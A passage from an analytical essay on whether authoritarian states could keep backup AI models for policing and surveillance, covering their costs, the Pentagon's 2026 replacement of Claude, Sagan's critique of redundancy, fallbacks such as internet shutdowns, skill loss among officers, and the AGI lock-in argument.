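China's official spending on public security, which includes police, courts and prisons, was roughly 1.4 trillion yuan (about $205 billion) a year in the early 2020s. The standby would cost about 0.2% of that. Even if it cost five times the estimate, that would be about 1% of the spending.

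Like the earlier example, the estimate assumes that small models have already filtered the video. If so, the chip shortage would not rule out a backup.

A province could save most of the money by keeping the second model on only eight chips, about the minimum for a very large model. Those chips could handle just 160 requests at once, while the four agencies make 24,000 on a normal evening. That would be enough to check a sample of the main model's decisions or handle a few urgent cases during an outage.

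These figures assume that the second model already exists. China has several open-weight families that a province can download for free, so the province mainly pays to run, adapt and test one. Training an independent model costs more. DeepSeek valued the chip time for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 at about $5.6 million, but this excluded earlier research, failed experiments and data preparation. A state could pay for all of that too, but it would still struggle to find training text without the gaps left by censors, or developers who did not copy the answers of existing models.

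Testing is fairly cheap if testers know the right answers. To show with 95% confidence that two models both misjudge fewer than one case in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 cases with no joint errors. If an expert took half an hour to prepare each case, this would take 15,000 hours, or about eight people working for a year. Police files are harder to use because the right answer is often unknown.

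### Seven months to replace a model

A state without a ready backup would have to replace its model after discovering the fault. The US Defense Department tried to replace a model in 2026. Claude, Anthropic's model family, had been the first AI approved for the department's classified networks, and the department had come to depend on it. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using the company's products.

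CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes the instructions that followed on 6 March. Commanders had 180 days to remove the products from their systems, including nuclear weapons and missile defence systems. Only the department's chief information officer could grant an exemption, and only for critical operations with "no viable alternative".

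On 10 September, two weeks after Hegseth's deadline, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that the move was about 90% complete. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also said all the work on Maven, the military's main platform for intelligence data, had moved months earlier. The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after the original order. But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, staff were still using Claude the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran.

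Much of the delay probably came from the systems around the model. Maven used many instructions and workflows that its maker, Palantir, had built with Anthropic's coding tool, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Replacements also needed security approval, and Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated in March that certifying one could take 12 to 18 months. The department moved faster, but other large American developers were ready to supply it, and OpenAI had announced a deal by early March.

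Staff slowed the change too. Some put off removing Claude, or prepared to go back to it, because they expected the dispute to end. They also disagreed about whether the alternatives were as good as Claude. A contractor told Military Times that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael, however, told Vincent that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster.

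Claude kept working throughout, so the case shows only how long a planned replacement takes. If the model were lost suddenly, officials might skip some of the approvals, but they would have no model while they rebuilt the workflows. If the fault were a blind spot, they might keep using the faulty model for months, long enough for a secret group to grow.

Organisations that already use several models should manage better. The defence company Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the order because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). This was the company's own forecast, made before the change. After the department's experience, Michael called its reliance on one model a mistake, even apart from the dispute.

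### When a backup adds to the danger

The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued that extra protection can increase the risks it is supposed to reduce, whereas Landau's case for redundancy assumed that extra parts make a system safer. Sagan's article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, was about American plans to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Backups can fail together from a hidden common cause. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes a DC-10 airliner whose several hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage. An accident destroyed that part, and the aircraft lost all its hydraulics at once. A backup can also add a new danger. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* repeats Sagan's example of an aircraft with two extra engines, which is less likely to lose all its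 power but more likely to have an engine explode.

In Lin's city, the equivalent might be the switch that sends each file to the main model or its backup. If the switch fails 0.1% of the time and stops both models when it does, it adds as much joint failure as a *b* of 10%. Engineers could let each office bypass the switch, but the bypass would need testing too.

Sagan also argued that people work less carefully when others share their responsibility. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, yet it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem. A police analyst working alone might catch 90% of a model's errors and miss 10%. If two analysts each relax and catch only 60%, they will together miss 16%, even if their misses are independent. Two AI models do not relax, but an officer who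 knows that both have checked a file might read it less carefully.

Backups can also encourage risk-taking. A ministry with a standby model might decide it could safely dismiss its clerks, or use the idle chips for other work until no spare capacity was left. Either decision would save money at first but leave the ministry with less to fall back on when the main model failed.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two parts of this argument. Common causes of failure could make the whole system less safe, while shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of common causes. Risk-taking did not make the system backfire. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, accepts that the problems are real but argues that they only show the need for careful planning. Extra guards may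 still bring a large benefit, and so may a standby model if its operators test the switch to it and keep capacity free for it.

### Who would control the second system?

An independent backup needs its own engineers, servers and copies of the files. An ambitious official would need the same things to watch the ruler's allies or help a rival. A ruler may therefore prefer a second copy of the main system, run by the same ministry, although it protects him from fewer faults.

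Extra protectors have sometimes turned out to be the threat. Two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's guards killed her in October 1984. One had guarded her for years, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* notes that the other was a recent addition. The officer in charge of her security had prepared mainly for an attack from outside.

A supplier can look threatening for similar reasons. At the end of September 2026, an American appeals court upheld one of the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has challenged the ruling. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court still gave weight to Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability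 to send updates. By that reasoning, each additional developer gives another outsider influence over the police. A regime that distrusted its suppliers could install downloaded models and check each update itself, but it would then have to trust its own engineers.

Rulers have long accepted a similar risk by paying for rival security services to guard against coups, and putting the two models under separate agencies could offer the same protection. But the backup might start with half the records missing if the party kept the two systems' files apart, and an error in shared files would affect both systems.

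### Police, soldiers and internet shutdowns

An authoritarian state has crude backups that need no AI model. Each replaces judgments about individuals with a rule for everyone. During a curfew, an officer doesn't need a person's risk rating because anyone on the street is breaking the rule. An internet shutdown blocks posts without anyone reading them.

Curfews and internet shutdowns can work for a long time in one region. After deadly riots in July 2009, the Chinese authorities cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months. But these measures cannot renew a trading permit or find a secret group.

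Internet shutdowns are expensive. The OECD estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown in 2011 cost at least $90 million in direct losses, and estimates for Iran's shutdown of January 2026 ran to tens of millions of dollars a day. China's economy is far larger and depends more on online payments and deliveries. Its output is roughly $55 billion a day, so a national shutdown that reduced output by 1% would cost $550 million a day, more than the standby models would cost in a year.

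A government can limit the damage from an internet shutdown by blocking only social media, cutting off only one province, or keeping banks and official networks online. But a shutdown also shows everyone that something is wrong, and Nepal's ban on social media helped bring people out to protest. If state offices reach their model through the public internet, a shutdown would cut them off as well.

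Police and soldiers can deal with crowds if there are enough of them and they obey. Automation changes this mainly by reducing how many people a government thinks it needs. China still relies heavily on officers and informants, so it could probably fall back on them today. A state that had used models for 20 years to justify smaller police forces might not be able to.

### Do the skills survive?

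When the Pentagon began to withdraw Claude, some staff went back to searching large data sets by hand in programs such as Excel. One official complained that the change was wasteful, but staff could make it because the government had used Claude for only about two years and people evidently still remembered the older method.

That memory fades as staff leave. If 8% of a force leaves each year, 43% of the officers who worked before automation remain after ten years, and 19% after 20. Those who remain may not have assessed a file unaided for years. Managers can speed up the loss. One American official told Vincent that he refuses to look at work his team has not put through an AI at least once, so that they learn to use it.

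A regime could preserve the skills with regular drills. One day a month without the model would take about 5% of each officer's working time, or five full-time posts in an office of 100 people. The regime would also need current paper files, or at least a list that officers could print at short notice. Drills could also expose the model's mistakes, since an officer who assessed Lin from the original video might notice the delivery van that the model had left out.

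Local leaders who compete to report progress on AI have little reason to hold a day without the model, because it looks like lost output. An order from above does not guarantee that a city is prepared. Xi'an's health-code system crashed for a second time days after a central official had told the city to prevent another crash.

### Could copying make digital control sturdier than human control?

Software, unlike people, does not retire or forget. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues from differences like these that digital institutions could be far more stable than human ones. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do essentially all the mental work people do, not the models that police use now.

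The argument is that AGI would make it possible to store complex goals digitally, error correction could then preserve them exactly, and copies in many places would protect them from large accidents. On this view, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent opponents could interrupt an institution built this way. A human bureaucracy has no comparable protection, because each generation of officials interprets its orders a little differently.

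Error correction works by comparing copies. Suppose a state keeps three copies of a file, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of random damage at a particular place. If the state trusts the two that agree, an error occurs there only when at least two copies are damaged in that place, which happens about three times in a million. More copies would make the error rarer.

This is a strong argument about loss and gradual drift, and it already applies to downloaded models. But comparing the copies detects only differences between them. If the model already misread the dialect when the state first saved it, all three copies have the same flaw and the check won't detect it. If engineers in Lin's city then repaired their copy, an automatic check could treat the repair as damage and restore the flaw.

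An AGI might avoid this by looking for its own mistakes or by comparing itself with systems built in other ways. Current models are poor at finding their own mistakes because they tend to approve errors they would have made themselves. The exception for intelligent opponents also matters more for a police state than it may seem. People who notice that posts in their dialect stay up, and save that knowledge for the day of a march, are such opponents, and they need to find the flaw only once.
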